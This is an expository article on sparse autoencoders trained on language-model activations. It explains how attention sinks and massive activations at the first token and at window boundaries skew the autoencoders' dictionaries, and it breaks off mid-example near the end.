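# First-position and window-boundary features in sparse autoencoders, and random cropping as a remedy

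## Sparse autoencoders and the windows of text they are trained on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. It reconstructs each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction represents something a person can name, such as a topic, a grammatical role or a piece of code syntax. Some directions instead track a token's position in the window of text given to the model, especially whether the token came first. One possible remedy is random cropping, which means starting the windows at random points in the text instead of at fixed ones. How much it could help depends on how position gets into the activations. That depends partly on how the text is cut into windows, which SAE papers tend to leave to an appendix.

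### The residual stream and the autoencoder

A transformer language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps one vector for each token, which every layer updates by adding to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, writes the update at layer $\ell$ in two steps:

$$h^{(\ell+1/2)} = h^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(h^{(\ell)}), \qquad h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell+1/2)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}(h^{(\ell+1/2)})$$

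The attention step brings in information from other tokens. The MLP step, a small feed-forward network, works on the token's own vector. In GPT-style models, attention runs only backwards, so a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it in the same input.

The vector is not very long: 768 numbers in GPT-2, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. According to the superposition hypothesis, models nevertheless represent far more concepts than that, each as a direction, with only a few in use at any one token. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the baseline form. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and an SAE with $n$ units, the encoder and decoder are

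$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. A *feature* is one unit of the SAE. The number $z_j$ is its activation on a given token, and column $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The features together make up the *dictionary*, and there are normally more of them than there are coordinates in the input vector. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses four features per coordinate, which gives 3,072 for GPT-2, while the largest SAE of Gao and colleagues has 16 million.

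A dictionary that wide could copy its input without finding any structure in it, so training has to limit how many features are active at once. The older way is to add a penalty to the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The L1 term penalizes the total size of the activations. A larger $\lambda$ drives more of them to zero, but the penalty also shrinks the ones that remain. The TopK method avoids this shrinkage by keeping the $k$ largest activations and zeroing the rest, $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$, and its loss is just $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$. Researchers report the number of active features per token as $L_0$, which they set directly under TopK by choosing $k$. Delisle and Tan use $k = 64$. TopK applies the same $k$ to every token, including the first in the input. BatchTopK, a later variant, fixes only the average over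 a batch, so some tokens can use more features than others.

Neither loss contains a term for meaning. A direction is useful in the dictionary if it lowers the squared error on the training vectors enough, whether those vectors are similar because they all come from legal contracts or because they all come from the same position in the input.

The usual measure of how well an SAE reconstructs is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), which Delisle and Tan define as

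$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of zero means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of one means that the SAE does no better than guessing the mean every time. (Papers that report "variance explained" give one minus this number.) Gao and colleagues use the same ratio, but they first centre each vector and scale it to unit length, so one should not set their figures beside figures computed on raw activations.

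Because FVU counts squared error, a direction along which the activations vary enormously can dominate it. Delisle and Tan therefore also compute a *content FVU*. They take PC1, the first principal component, which is the direction along which the activations vary most, and remove it from numerator and denominator alike. With $v_1$ as the unit vector along PC1 and $P_\perp = I - v_1 v_1^\top$,

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|P_\perp(x - \hat{x})\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|P_\perp(x - \bar{x})\|^2}$$

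"Content" is a convenient name for everything outside PC1, not a finding that everything outside PC1 is about content.

### From a document to a batch of vectors

A *window* is the run of tokens that goes into the language model at once. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used windows of 256 tokens for GPT-2. From a 900-token news article, their code keeps the first 256 tokens and discards the other 644. It would discard a 200-token article entirely. GPT-2 processes the window, and the code reads off one vector per token at the chosen layer. The code shuffles these 256 vectors in a buffer with vectors from many other articles, and the SAE trains on batches of 4,096 vectors from the buffer. Ge and colleagues repeat this for a billion tokens, or roughly four million windows.

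The activations are shuffled because those from different positions in one document are often highly correlated, as Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. A batch taken from a single article would give the SAE 256 similar vectors. Shuffling mixes articles and positions within each batch, and the SAE receives each vector with no record of its neighbours or its position.

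It is easy to conclude that position has thereby dropped out of the problem, but it has not. Write $u_{s,0}, \dots, u_{s,t}$ for the tokens of window $s$ up to place $t$. The vector at that place is a function of exactly those tokens:

$$h_{s,t} = F(u_{s,0}, u_{s,1}, \dots, u_{s,t})$$

Shuffling changes the order in which the SAE receives the pairs $(s,t)$ and removes the label $t$, but it leaves every $h_{s,t}$ unchanged, including any effect of where the window started. GPT-2 adds a positional embedding to each token's vector, so Ge and colleagues write the residual stream as a sum of feature contributions, error terms and that embedding. At the start of the window, the vector depends on a single token and no context. That token also tends to become an attention sink, meaning that many attention heads direct much of their attention to it although its content is of little use to them.

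Shuffling also spreads first-position vectors very evenly across training batches. With full windows of $L$ tokens, one vector in $L$ comes from the first position, which is 1.6% for the 64-token windows of Gao and colleagues and 0.4% for the 256-token windows of Ge and colleagues. At 0.4%, a batch of 4,096 vectors contains 16 of them on average, so practically every training step includes some.

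### Index, offset and available context

"Position" can mean at least three things, and the argument about cropping depends on distinguishing them. The *window index* is a token's place in its window, and the *document offset* is its place in its source document, both counted from zero. The *available context* is the number of earlier tokens that attention could reach when the model computed the token's vector.

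For a model with ordinary causal attention, the available context equals the window index, which is probably why people use the terms interchangeably. The two differ if the window is padded on the left, because an attention mask hides the padding, or if the code blocks attention across document boundaries. Even when they are equal, some of the available context may come from an unrelated document earlier in the window. With window index $i$, document offset $o$, and no special token at the front, the number of visible tokens from the same document is $\min(i, o)$.

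A toy example shows how the cutting affects these numbers. Document A has six tokens, a0 to a5, document B has seven, b0 to b6, and each window holds four tokens. E is an end-of-text token between documents, and S is a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many models expect at the start of the input.

- Keeping only the start of each document gives two windows: a0 a1 a2 a3, and b0 b1 b2 b3.
- Joining the documents into one stream and cutting it into fixed blocks gives a0 a1 a2 a3, then a4 a5 E b0, then b1 b2 b3 b4, with b5 b6 E left over.
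- Cutting the same stream but starting every window with a BOS token gives S a0 a1 a2, then S a3 a4 a5, then S E b0 b1, then S b2 b3 b4, then S b5 b6 E.

The table tracks b0 and b2, the first and third tokens of document B, through all of these, assuming that attention can cross from one document into the next.

| Way of cutting | Token | Window index | Document offset | Available context | Of that, from document B |
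|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of each document | b0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start of each document | b2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Packed stream | b0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Packed stream | b2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Packed stream with BOS | b0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Packed stream with BOS | b2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When a dataset keeps only the start of each document, every token's index, offset and available context are the same number. A feature that fires at index zero in such data may be responding to the lack of context, the positional embedding, or the way articles open, and counting activations on the same windows cannot distinguish these. Document openings are also unrepresentative of text in general. The documentation for the interpretability library TransformerLens, in *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module*, warns of an "early-token bias" and gives the example of news articles that start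 with "CNN".

The text at offset zero also depends on what counts as a document. Delisle and Tan tokenise each entry of WikiText-103 (a collection of Wikipedia text) separately and truncate it to 128 tokens. These entries are paragraphs, so offset zero is usually the start of a paragraph partway through an article.

TransformerLens offers packing as the remedy for early-token bias. Its function joins the documents with end-of-text tokens and reshapes the stream into rows of equal length. Raschka, in *input target pretraining examples*, describes a similar practice in language model pretraining, where packing avoids wasting computation on padding. In a packed stream, a token's index still matches the amount of context available to it, but its offset within the document can differ from both. The token at index zero can come from anywhere in a document. In the example, a4 and b1 are both at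 index zero, cut off from the text that preceded them, while b0, which opens a document, is at index three after three unrelated tokens.

The cuts also fall in the same places each time. In the grouping code in Stanford NLP's *Source code for src.corpora.tokenization_utils*, the stride (the distance between the starts of consecutive windows) defaults to the window length. Each token therefore stays in one window, at one index, on every pass over the data. A shorter stride would make windows overlap and give the same token several indices.

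Adding a BOS token to the front of each window puts the same token at index zero every time. The vector there depends only on that token, so every window contributes the same vector at index zero (up to rounding). Ordinary text begins at index one, where b2 can attend to the BOS token but to no earlier text. TransformerLens puts a BOS token at the front of each row by default. The sample settings in *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the manual for the SAE training library SAELens, do the same, with windows of 128 tokens and end-of-text tokens between documents. Wang and colleagues instead put a BOS token before the start of each document, use windows of 1,024 tokens, and leave the BOS vectors out of the SAE's training data. In that arrangement, index and offset always differ by one.

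### Position-zero and boundary-aligned features

A *position-zero feature* fires almost only at window index zero, whatever token is there. In the packed stream without BOS, it would fire on a0, a4 and b1, which have nothing in common as text. If every window starts with a BOS token, a position-zero feature is indistinguishable from a BOS detector on the training data, because no other token ever appears at index zero.

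A *boundary-aligned feature* is a feature whose firing depends on the distance from a boundary. The boundary may be part of the text, such as the start of a document or paragraph, or it may come from cutting the text into blocks. A feature that fires on a0 and b0 in the packed stream follows document starts, which is not a flaw, since a model may well represent where documents begin. A feature that fires on the first three tokens of every block, wherever the block falls, follows the cut. If the SAE had trained only on document starts, the features' firing on that data would not distinguish these two cases. A position-zero feature is the narrowest case of alignment with the cut, since it fires at distance zero and almost nowhere else.

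Researchers still train SAEs without removing the first position. Mendoza-Smith truncates or pads text from the Pile, a large mixed corpus, to 128 tokens, runs Pythia-70M on it, and trains on the vectors from all 128 positions of every window. The 210,000 vectors correspond to about 1,640 windows, each with one first-position vector. The SAE trains for 5,000 steps on shuffled batches of 256, so it sees about two first-position vectors per batch and some 10,000 over the run, counting repeats. This is acceptable by the field's standards, and the paper is about a cheaper decoder, not position. But each of those 10,000 presentations counts in a TopK SAE's loss like any other, with its own 64 active features and its own squared error. How large that error can get depends on what the language model does at the first token.

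## Why the first position looks different inside the model

In the middle layers of most trained language models, the vector at the first token is far longer than those at ordinary tokens, and it hardly depends on which token is there. Both result from a constraint on attention.

### Attention weights have to sum to one

An attention head compares a query vector $q_i$, computed from the current token, with a key vector $k_j$ for each visible token, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

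$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{w \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_w/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the head's vectors, and the value vector $v_j$ is what the head copies from token $j$. The weights are all positive and sum to one, so a head cannot switch itself off by giving every token zero weight. For example, a head might respond when the previous token is an apostrophe. Most tokens don't follow an apostrophe, but the head must still distribute its weight at those tokens. If it spreads the weight evenly, it adds an average of unrelated value vectors to the residual stream.

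An idle attention head can keep its output small by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. That token has to be visible wherever the head is idle, and under causal masking only the first token is visible to all the others, so it becomes an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that responds to apostrophes in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. When there is no apostrophe, the head attends to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, whose value vector is the shortest in the paper's example sentence.

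*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama-3-8B, the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than average, although its residual stream vector is much longer. The first token gets high attention scores because its key points in a direction close to that of the other tokens' queries. Its advantage in score can be fairly small. If 99 other tokens all have the same score, a first token that scores 6.8 higher receives 90% of the attention weight.

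Researchers measure this with the *sink rate*, the share of a model's attention heads whose average attention to the first position exceeds a threshold. With the usual threshold of 0.3, Llama-3.1-8B has a sink rate of 94%. With a threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues get 46% for the same model and 78% for the 405-billion-parameter version.

### How the massive activation gets there

A massive activation is a very large value in a few coordinates of the residual stream, at a few tokens. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these values through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early MLPs add them, and one or a few late steps cancel them by adding their opposite. The layers in between contribute a hundred to a thousand times less to the same coordinates, so the values persist until they are cancelled. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers,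 the MLP of the seventh layer adds the massive activation and the MLPs of the last two layers cancel it.

The MLPs in these models compute

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\tilde h) \odot W_{\mathrm{up}}\tilde h\big)$$

where $\tilde h$ is the token's vector after normalization and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged. For the affected tokens it behaves nearly like the identity, which makes each output coordinate a quadratic function of the input. In the coordinates with massive activations, a single direction $s$ dominates that function:

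$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2$$

The factor $\lambda_k$ is very large, and $s$ is nearly the same for all these coordinates, so they grow together in fixed proportions. Because of the square, a token whose vector has a cosine of 0.9 with $s$ gets 81 times the output of a token with a cosine of 0.1.

The first token reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself. Its single attention weight is therefore one in every head, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. Other tokens receive a mixture that depends on their context. Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at the first position in turn. In all seven models they tested, at least 98.4% of items produced a massive activation there, while the same items rarely did so at later positions. The items that produced none at the first position were mostly rare characters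 whose embeddings had barely changed during training.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, add an account of how the first token stands out before any MLP has amplified it. Mixing shortens vectors. They model the value vectors as unit vectors that all have cosine $\alpha$ with a common axis, and derive the expected squared length of the attention output for weights $p_j$:

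$$\mathbb{E}\,\|o\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j p_j^2\Big]$$

At index zero the sum is one. With even attention over 64 tokens it is 1/64, and the output shrinks towards $\alpha$. Without a BOS token, the measured average length of the first layer's attention output in Llama-3.1-8B also falls, from 0.87 at index zero to 0.66 at index 8 and 0.59 at index 64. The early MLPs amplify this modest difference, and after two layers the first-position vectors of different texts point in almost the same direction.

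Peng and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Li and others, in which a token in the middle of a text became a sink when it was blocked from attending to anything before it. The trigger in these models therefore seems to be the lack of available context, and window index matters only because the token at index zero has no earlier context. Llama has little other information for identifying that token, since its rotary position encoding conveys distances between tokens, not absolute positions. GPT-2's positional embedding also marks index zero directly, which provides a second way for a sink to form there. If a packed window has a mask that blocks attention across document boundaries, the first token of each document also has no earlier tokens to attend to. Such a window should then have several massive activations, though this is an inference from the mechanism.

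### Sinks and massive activations can come apart

Before each attention or MLP step, these models rescale the token's vector to a standard length. If a few coordinates are enormous, rescaling leaves the others close to zero. The enormous coordinates keep fixed proportions to one another, so the rescaled vector is nearly the same for every affected token. Each attention head therefore computes an almost constant key at the first position. Massive activations are one way to produce an attention sink, because training can align the other tokens' queries with this key.

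Sun and colleagues tested whether this is the only way by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one component at a time. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each step's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
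| The same, with input normalization only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function (DynamicTanh) instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate computed from the current vector, one per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate that ignores the input, one per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Three of the modified models keep their sinks while the massive activations nearly disappear. The last row shows the reverse, a low sink rate with activations ten times the usual size. That row calls for some caution because Sun and colleagues measure the sink rate on 64-token inputs, and this model's training loss never covered such early positions. Still, sinks and massive activations clearly respond to different things. An SAE trained on the residual stream receives only vectors, not attention weights,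 so the last column matters more for its squared error than the sink rate does.

### When sinks form, and what they do

Gu and colleagues found attention sinks in small models and even on random token sequences. The sinks emerge during pretraining, once the model has trained effectively on enough data. Small learning rates weaken them and weight decay strengthens them. Sun and colleagues found the same effects. Using a quarter of the standard learning rate lowered the sink rate from 46% to 19%, and switching off weight decay lowered it to 34%, even though the largest activation tripled to 12,275. Gu and colleagues also moved the sink away from the first position by changing the loss function or the data, so models learn the usual location from a particular kind of training.

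Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect a deep model from over-mixing. Attention averages vectors, and after enough rounds of averaging the tokens become hard to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much a small change to token $i$'s input can alter token $j$'s final vector. The bound sums over all paths from $i$ to $j$ through the layers, and each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it. Attention to the sink leaves less weight for these paths, which lowers the bound. They also replaced one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" with "best", and measured how far the change spread. It spread much further without the BOS token. But removing the BOS token from a model that relies on it may do other damage, so the experiment does not isolate mixing.

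The theory also predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer contexts. Barbero and colleagues confirmed this in models with 120 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens, where sinks were almost absent at a context length of 128 and much more common at longer lengths. Sun and colleagues dispute the prediction, reporting sink rates of 42%, 46% and 46% at maximum lengths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096. Their models are far larger and were trained on twenty times as much text, and Barbero and colleagues' small short-context models may not have trained long enough to develop sinks.

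Sun and colleagues prefer to interpret the sink as a makeshift gate that lets a head contribute little when it has nothing to contribute. Their gating results support this. Sinks nearly vanish, without worsening perplexity, when each head gets a real gate that depends on the current vector, but they remain when the gate's value is fixed. These results are also compatible with the over-mixing account, because a closed gate prevents mixing as well as a sink does. The choice between the two accounts matters little for SAEs, because in both the model benefits from a constant vector at the first position that is unrelated to the text.

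### The BOS token or the position

Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models on 30 billion tokens under several arrangements to separate the effect of the BOS token from that of index zero. They then tested some of the models both with and without a BOS token. In the table, "own document only" means that attention could not cross document boundaries during training.

| BOS token in training | Attention in training | Test input | Sink rate | Loss |
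|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole window | Text | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Always first in the window | Whole window | BOS + text | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Always first in the window | Whole window | Text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| None | Own document only | Text | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| Before each document | Own document only | BOS + text | 83.3% | 2.67 |
| Before each document | Own document only | Text | 50.2% | 2.68 |

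A model trained without a BOS token forms its attention sink on whatever token comes first. If every training sequence began with a BOS token, the model depends on it so completely that its predictions collapse without it. If the BOS token only marked document starts, the model uses it as the sink when it is present and otherwise uses the first ordinary token.

Large released models also differ in how much their attention sinks depend on BOS. When Peng and colleagues removed BOS from Llama-3.1-8B, the sink rate fell only from 93.7% to 89.4%. The whole drop was in the first two layers; from the third layer on, the rate was 95.4% with or without BOS. In Mistral-7B, the sink rate fell from 87.5% to 1.9%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited stretch before it, so BOS is soon out of range. They did not test that explanation,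 and the experiment by Barbero and colleagues suggests another, that Mistral's training windows may always have begun with BOS. Neither explanation is quite satisfactory. Mistral's loss improved slightly without BOS, from 2.44 to 2.39, whereas the small model that had always seen BOS first performed much worse without it.

The BOS token affects how quickly a sink forms. Peng and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters, and after 20 billion tokens the sink rate was 36% with BOS and 10% without. After 100 billion tokens it was 77% with BOS and 80% without. They suggest that predicting the next token from BOS is easy and soon learned, while learning to predict it from a varying first token keeps interfering with the sink. If so, dropping the loss at the BOS position should raise the sink rate further. When they tried this at three learning rates, the sink rate rose at one and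 fell at the other two.

Delisle and Tan's comparison is the most relevant to SAEs because it measures how much of the activation variance the first principal component (PC1) explains. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 explains 96.6% of the variance at the middle layer with a BOS token and 98.2% without one. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the BOS token reduces PC1's share from 76.5% to 8.8%. So Llama's massive activation depends only on there being a first position, while Gemma-2-2B's depends on the BOS token. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen ordinarily run without a BOS token, and PC1 still explains a large share of their variance.

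### Sinks at later tokens

Full stops and newlines can also carry massive activations. According to Sun and colleagues, the embeddings of such tokens align with a learned scaling in the normalization step, which gives them unusually large normalized vectors. In many early heads, the token then attends to itself, almost regardless of the preceding tokens. Its attention output therefore contains little information from other tokens, much like that of a first token, and the same MLP amplifies it.

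Later massive activations can depend on earlier ones. *Mind the Spike* (2026) studies models that process both images and text, where some image tokens develop massive activations. Blocking these tokens from attending to the earlier text token with a massive activation suppressed the image tokens' massive activations on 75% to 100% of images.

Changing where the training text is cut moves the massive activation at index zero onto a different token, but a massive activation on a newline stays on that newline as long as the rest of its context doesn't change too much.

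### How much of the signal is positional

Delisle and Tan followed PC1 through Pythia-160M, a small open model with twelve layers, which they number from zero.

| Point in the model | PC1 share of variance |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% |
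| After final normalization | 6.0% |

In randomly initialized copies of the model, the share stays between 3.7% and 5.0% throughout, so the dominance comes from training rather than from the architecture alone. The rise, plateau and fall match the pattern that Sun and colleagues describe in larger models, except for the rebound at layer 11. Final normalization then removes most of the remaining dominance by putting all vectors on the same scale.

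It may seem odd that a few tokens can account for 93% of the variance. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of tokens is displaced by a distance $M$ along one direction, and that all other variation adds up to a variance of $\sigma^2$. The share of that direction is

$$w_1 = \frac{p(1-p)M^2}{p(1-p)M^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $p = 0.01$, a share of 93% requires $M \approx 37\sigma$. Massive activations can easily be that large.

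Delisle and Tan then tested whether the model uses this direction, and whether position alone determines a token's value along it. At the middle layer, they replaced each token's PC1 coefficient (its coordinate along PC1) with the average over all tokens, which removes the differences between tokens without setting the coordinate to zero. In a second version, they used the average over tokens at the same window index, which would change nothing if the coefficient depended only on the index. The losses below are cross-entropies in nats. The last column, calculated from them, gives the share of the first substitution's increase in loss that the second avoids.

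| Model | Unedited | PC1 deleted | Average for each position | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 99% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.975 | 4.198 | 4.054 | 65% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | 3.694 | 3.292 | 74% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.004 | 3.188 | 3.007 | 98% |
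| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | 3.089 | 2.761 | 99% |

Deleting PC1 from Llama raises the loss by 2.01 nats, which cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct next token to about one seventh of its former value. Deleting a random direction leaves the loss at 2.599. The model therefore depends on PC1, and putting back the average coefficient at each position recovers the lost performance. In Llama and Gemma, however, the token at index zero was always BOS in this experiment. Its vector never changes, so the average there is exact, and the result cannot separate the effect of the BOS token from that of the position. GPT-2 is more informative because its first tokens vary, and substituting their average coefficient still barely raises the loss.

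In Qwen, by contrast, the position averages leave the loss 1.86 nats above normal, so a large part of what PC1 does there depends on the text. Massive activations at later tokens would produce this result. If one text in fifty has a massive activation at index 20, averaging gives every text a fiftieth of it, and the text that had it loses nearly all of it. The Pythia models show a milder version of the same pattern, and in both families PC1 remains dominant when the first position is left out. However, the percentages in the table are shares of damage to the predictions, and loss may not rise in proportion to how much of the signal is missing.

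PC1 is also a poor predictor of position in general. Delisle and Tan fitted linear regressions that predict the logarithm of a token's position from its vector. In GPT-2, the full vector explains 99% of the variation, the vector without PC1 explains 83%, and PC1 alone explains 17%. For Llama, the figures are 95%, 74% and 17%. A massive activation at index zero separates the first token from the rest but does little to distinguish the twentieth token from the fiftieth. Information about later positions is mostly in other directions.

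To test where the signal comes from, Delisle and Tan also removed the PC1 component from the output of a single early MLP. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing it from the second layer's MLP raised the loss from 2.600 to 10.910, much more than deleting PC1 at the middle layer did. Restoring the original PC1 coefficient at the middle layer barely helped (10.819), since the layers in between had already run without it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the fourth layer's MLP was equally critical. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, neither of the two MLPs they tried mattered much. The explanation that one early MLP writes the massive activation is therefore well supported in Llama and Qwen, the families in which Sun and colleagues worked it out, but less so in the others.

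### Models built to avoid sinks

If sinks exist because softmax weights must sum to one, changing that rule should remove them. With sigmoid attention, each weight depends only on its own score and the weights can all be small at once. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in such models at sizes up to a billion parameters. A smaller change, which Sun and colleagues list among the known remedies, adds one to the denominator of the softmax:

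$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_{w \le i}\exp(s_{iw})}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$. If 100 tokens all have a score of −10, an ordinary softmax gives each of them 1%. With the extra one, all 100 together receive less than half a percent. A learned sink term works in the same way, except that training sets the size of the added number for each head.

Gated attention keeps the softmax and multiplies the head's output by a factor computed from the current token's vector. In the billion-parameter models of Peng and colleagues, gating brought the sink rate below 1% at two learning rates where ungated models had rates of 54% and 68%. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues, it also cut the largest activation by a factor of 19, which reduces that activation's contribution to a squared error by a factor of roughly 350. Sun and colleagues trained no SAEs on these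 models, but with this reduction the first position would probably no longer dominate the reconstruction loss. Its vector might still be recognizable, since the token there still has no context.

Peng and colleagues also propose the opposite approach, which is to build the sink into the model. Their Force-sink Masking reserves a few coordinates of the residual stream for the first position and the rest for all other positions. This raises the sink rate above 70% and reduces the need for extreme values. But wherever the mask applies, the first-position vectors are orthogonal to all others, so an SAE trained there would need separate features for the first position.

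Delisle and Tan report SAE results for DINOv2, a vision transformer, including a version with a dedicated place for this signal. In the standard model, some image patches have very long vectors, and PC1 accounts for 96% of the variance across patches. Delisle and Tan's SAEs leave 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside PC1. Adding registers, which are extra tokens with no image content that take over the long vectors, reduces PC1's share to about 4% and nearly closes the gap between the two error measures.

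## How the first position takes up part of the dictionary

With windows of 128 tokens, about 32 of the 4,096 vectors in a training batch come from the first position. Suppose each of these is 30 times as far from the mean of the other vectors as an ordinary vector is, so its squared distance is 900 times as large. If an ordinary vector contributes one unit of squared distance, the 32 first-position vectors contribute 28,800 units and the other 4,064 vectors contribute 4,064. Fewer than 1% of the vectors then account for about 88% of the total. Early in training, when an SAE does little better than predicting the mean, most of its loss comes from those 32 vectors.

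### One token's share of the variance

The earlier formula for PC1's share of the variance also covers this case. With one displaced token in each window of length $L$, at a distance of $D\sigma$ from the rest ($p = 1/L$ and $M = D\sigma$), it simplifies to about

$$w \approx \frac{D^2}{D^2 + L}$$

For $D = 30$, this share is 87.5% at a window length of 128 and 47% at 1,024. It falls to one half when $L = D^2$, here 900 tokens. Because $\sigma$ covers all coordinates at once, a displacement of $30\sigma$ is much larger relative to the spread along a single axis. If the ordinary variance were spread evenly over GPT-2's 768 coordinates, it would be about 830 standard deviations along any one of them.

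The formula assumes that all index-zero vectors sit at the same point, that no other token is displaced, and that neither $D$ nor $\sigma$ changes with window length. These assumptions hold up well for GPT-2 and for Llama-3.1-8B with a BOS token. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share on 128 passages, first truncated to 128 tokens and then to 512. Many of the passages are short, so the average length rises only from 77 to 100 tokens in GPT-2 and from 78 to 106 in Llama. The shares at the shorter length, 96.7% and 96.6%, imply $D \approx 47$ in both models. With that value, the formula predicts 95.7% and 95.4% at the longer length, and the measured shares are 95.6% and 95.5%. This is a weak test because the lengths differ by only about a third. But leaving out index zero reduces PC1's share to below 4% in both models, so the first position is the source of PC1's large share.

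The results for Pythia-160M are more complicated. Delisle and Tan evaluated a publicly released SAE for this model and measured PC1's share at three window lengths. The last column shows the formula's prediction for $D = 30$.

| Window length | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share without index zero | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 55.0% | 63.7% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | not reported | 30.5% |

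The predictions are close, but partly for the wrong reason, because other tokens must have massive activations too. If the first position were the only displaced token, leaving it out would remove PC1's dominance, as it does in GPT-2, but 80.0% remains at length 128.

To separate the two contributions, the formula can be rearranged as $D^2 = L\,w/(1-w)$. If several tokens in a window are displaced along PC1, the right-hand side is roughly the sum of their squared displacements. For the 128-token windows, that sum is 905 with index zero and 509 without it. For the 512-token windows, it is 1,022 with index zero and 624 without it. The first position therefore contributes about 396 and 398 respectively, so $D \approx 20$ rather than 30. On its own, it would give PC1 a share of 76% at length 128 and 16% at length 2,049.

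The contribution from the other tokens rises only from 509 to 624 when the windows become four times as long, which suggests that most of these tokens are near the start of the window. The total for 2,049-token windows is similar (1,011), although those windows contain packed text with end-of-sequence tokens between documents and the shorter ones do not. All of this is inferred from the variance shares, which do not identify the tokens, but the full stops and newlines that carry massive activations in other models are obvious candidates.

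### Many features for one direction

Training soon removes the imbalance in the loss. In Delisle and Tan's trained SAEs, error along PC1 makes up less than 0.3% of the total reconstruction error. But the effect on the dictionary lasts. For each of the ten language models they studied, the dictionary contains between 38 and 106 features, which they call *tiles*, that jointly reconstruct PC1, even though one feature pointing along PC1 should be enough to reconstruct the large, nearly constant part of every first-position vector.

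They attribute this to the TopK loss, which limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are. A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. Let PC1 be the horizontal axis and let the first-position vector be $(30, 0)$. A feature with direction $(1, 0)$ and activation 30 reconstructs it exactly. So do two features that each point 60° away from the axis:

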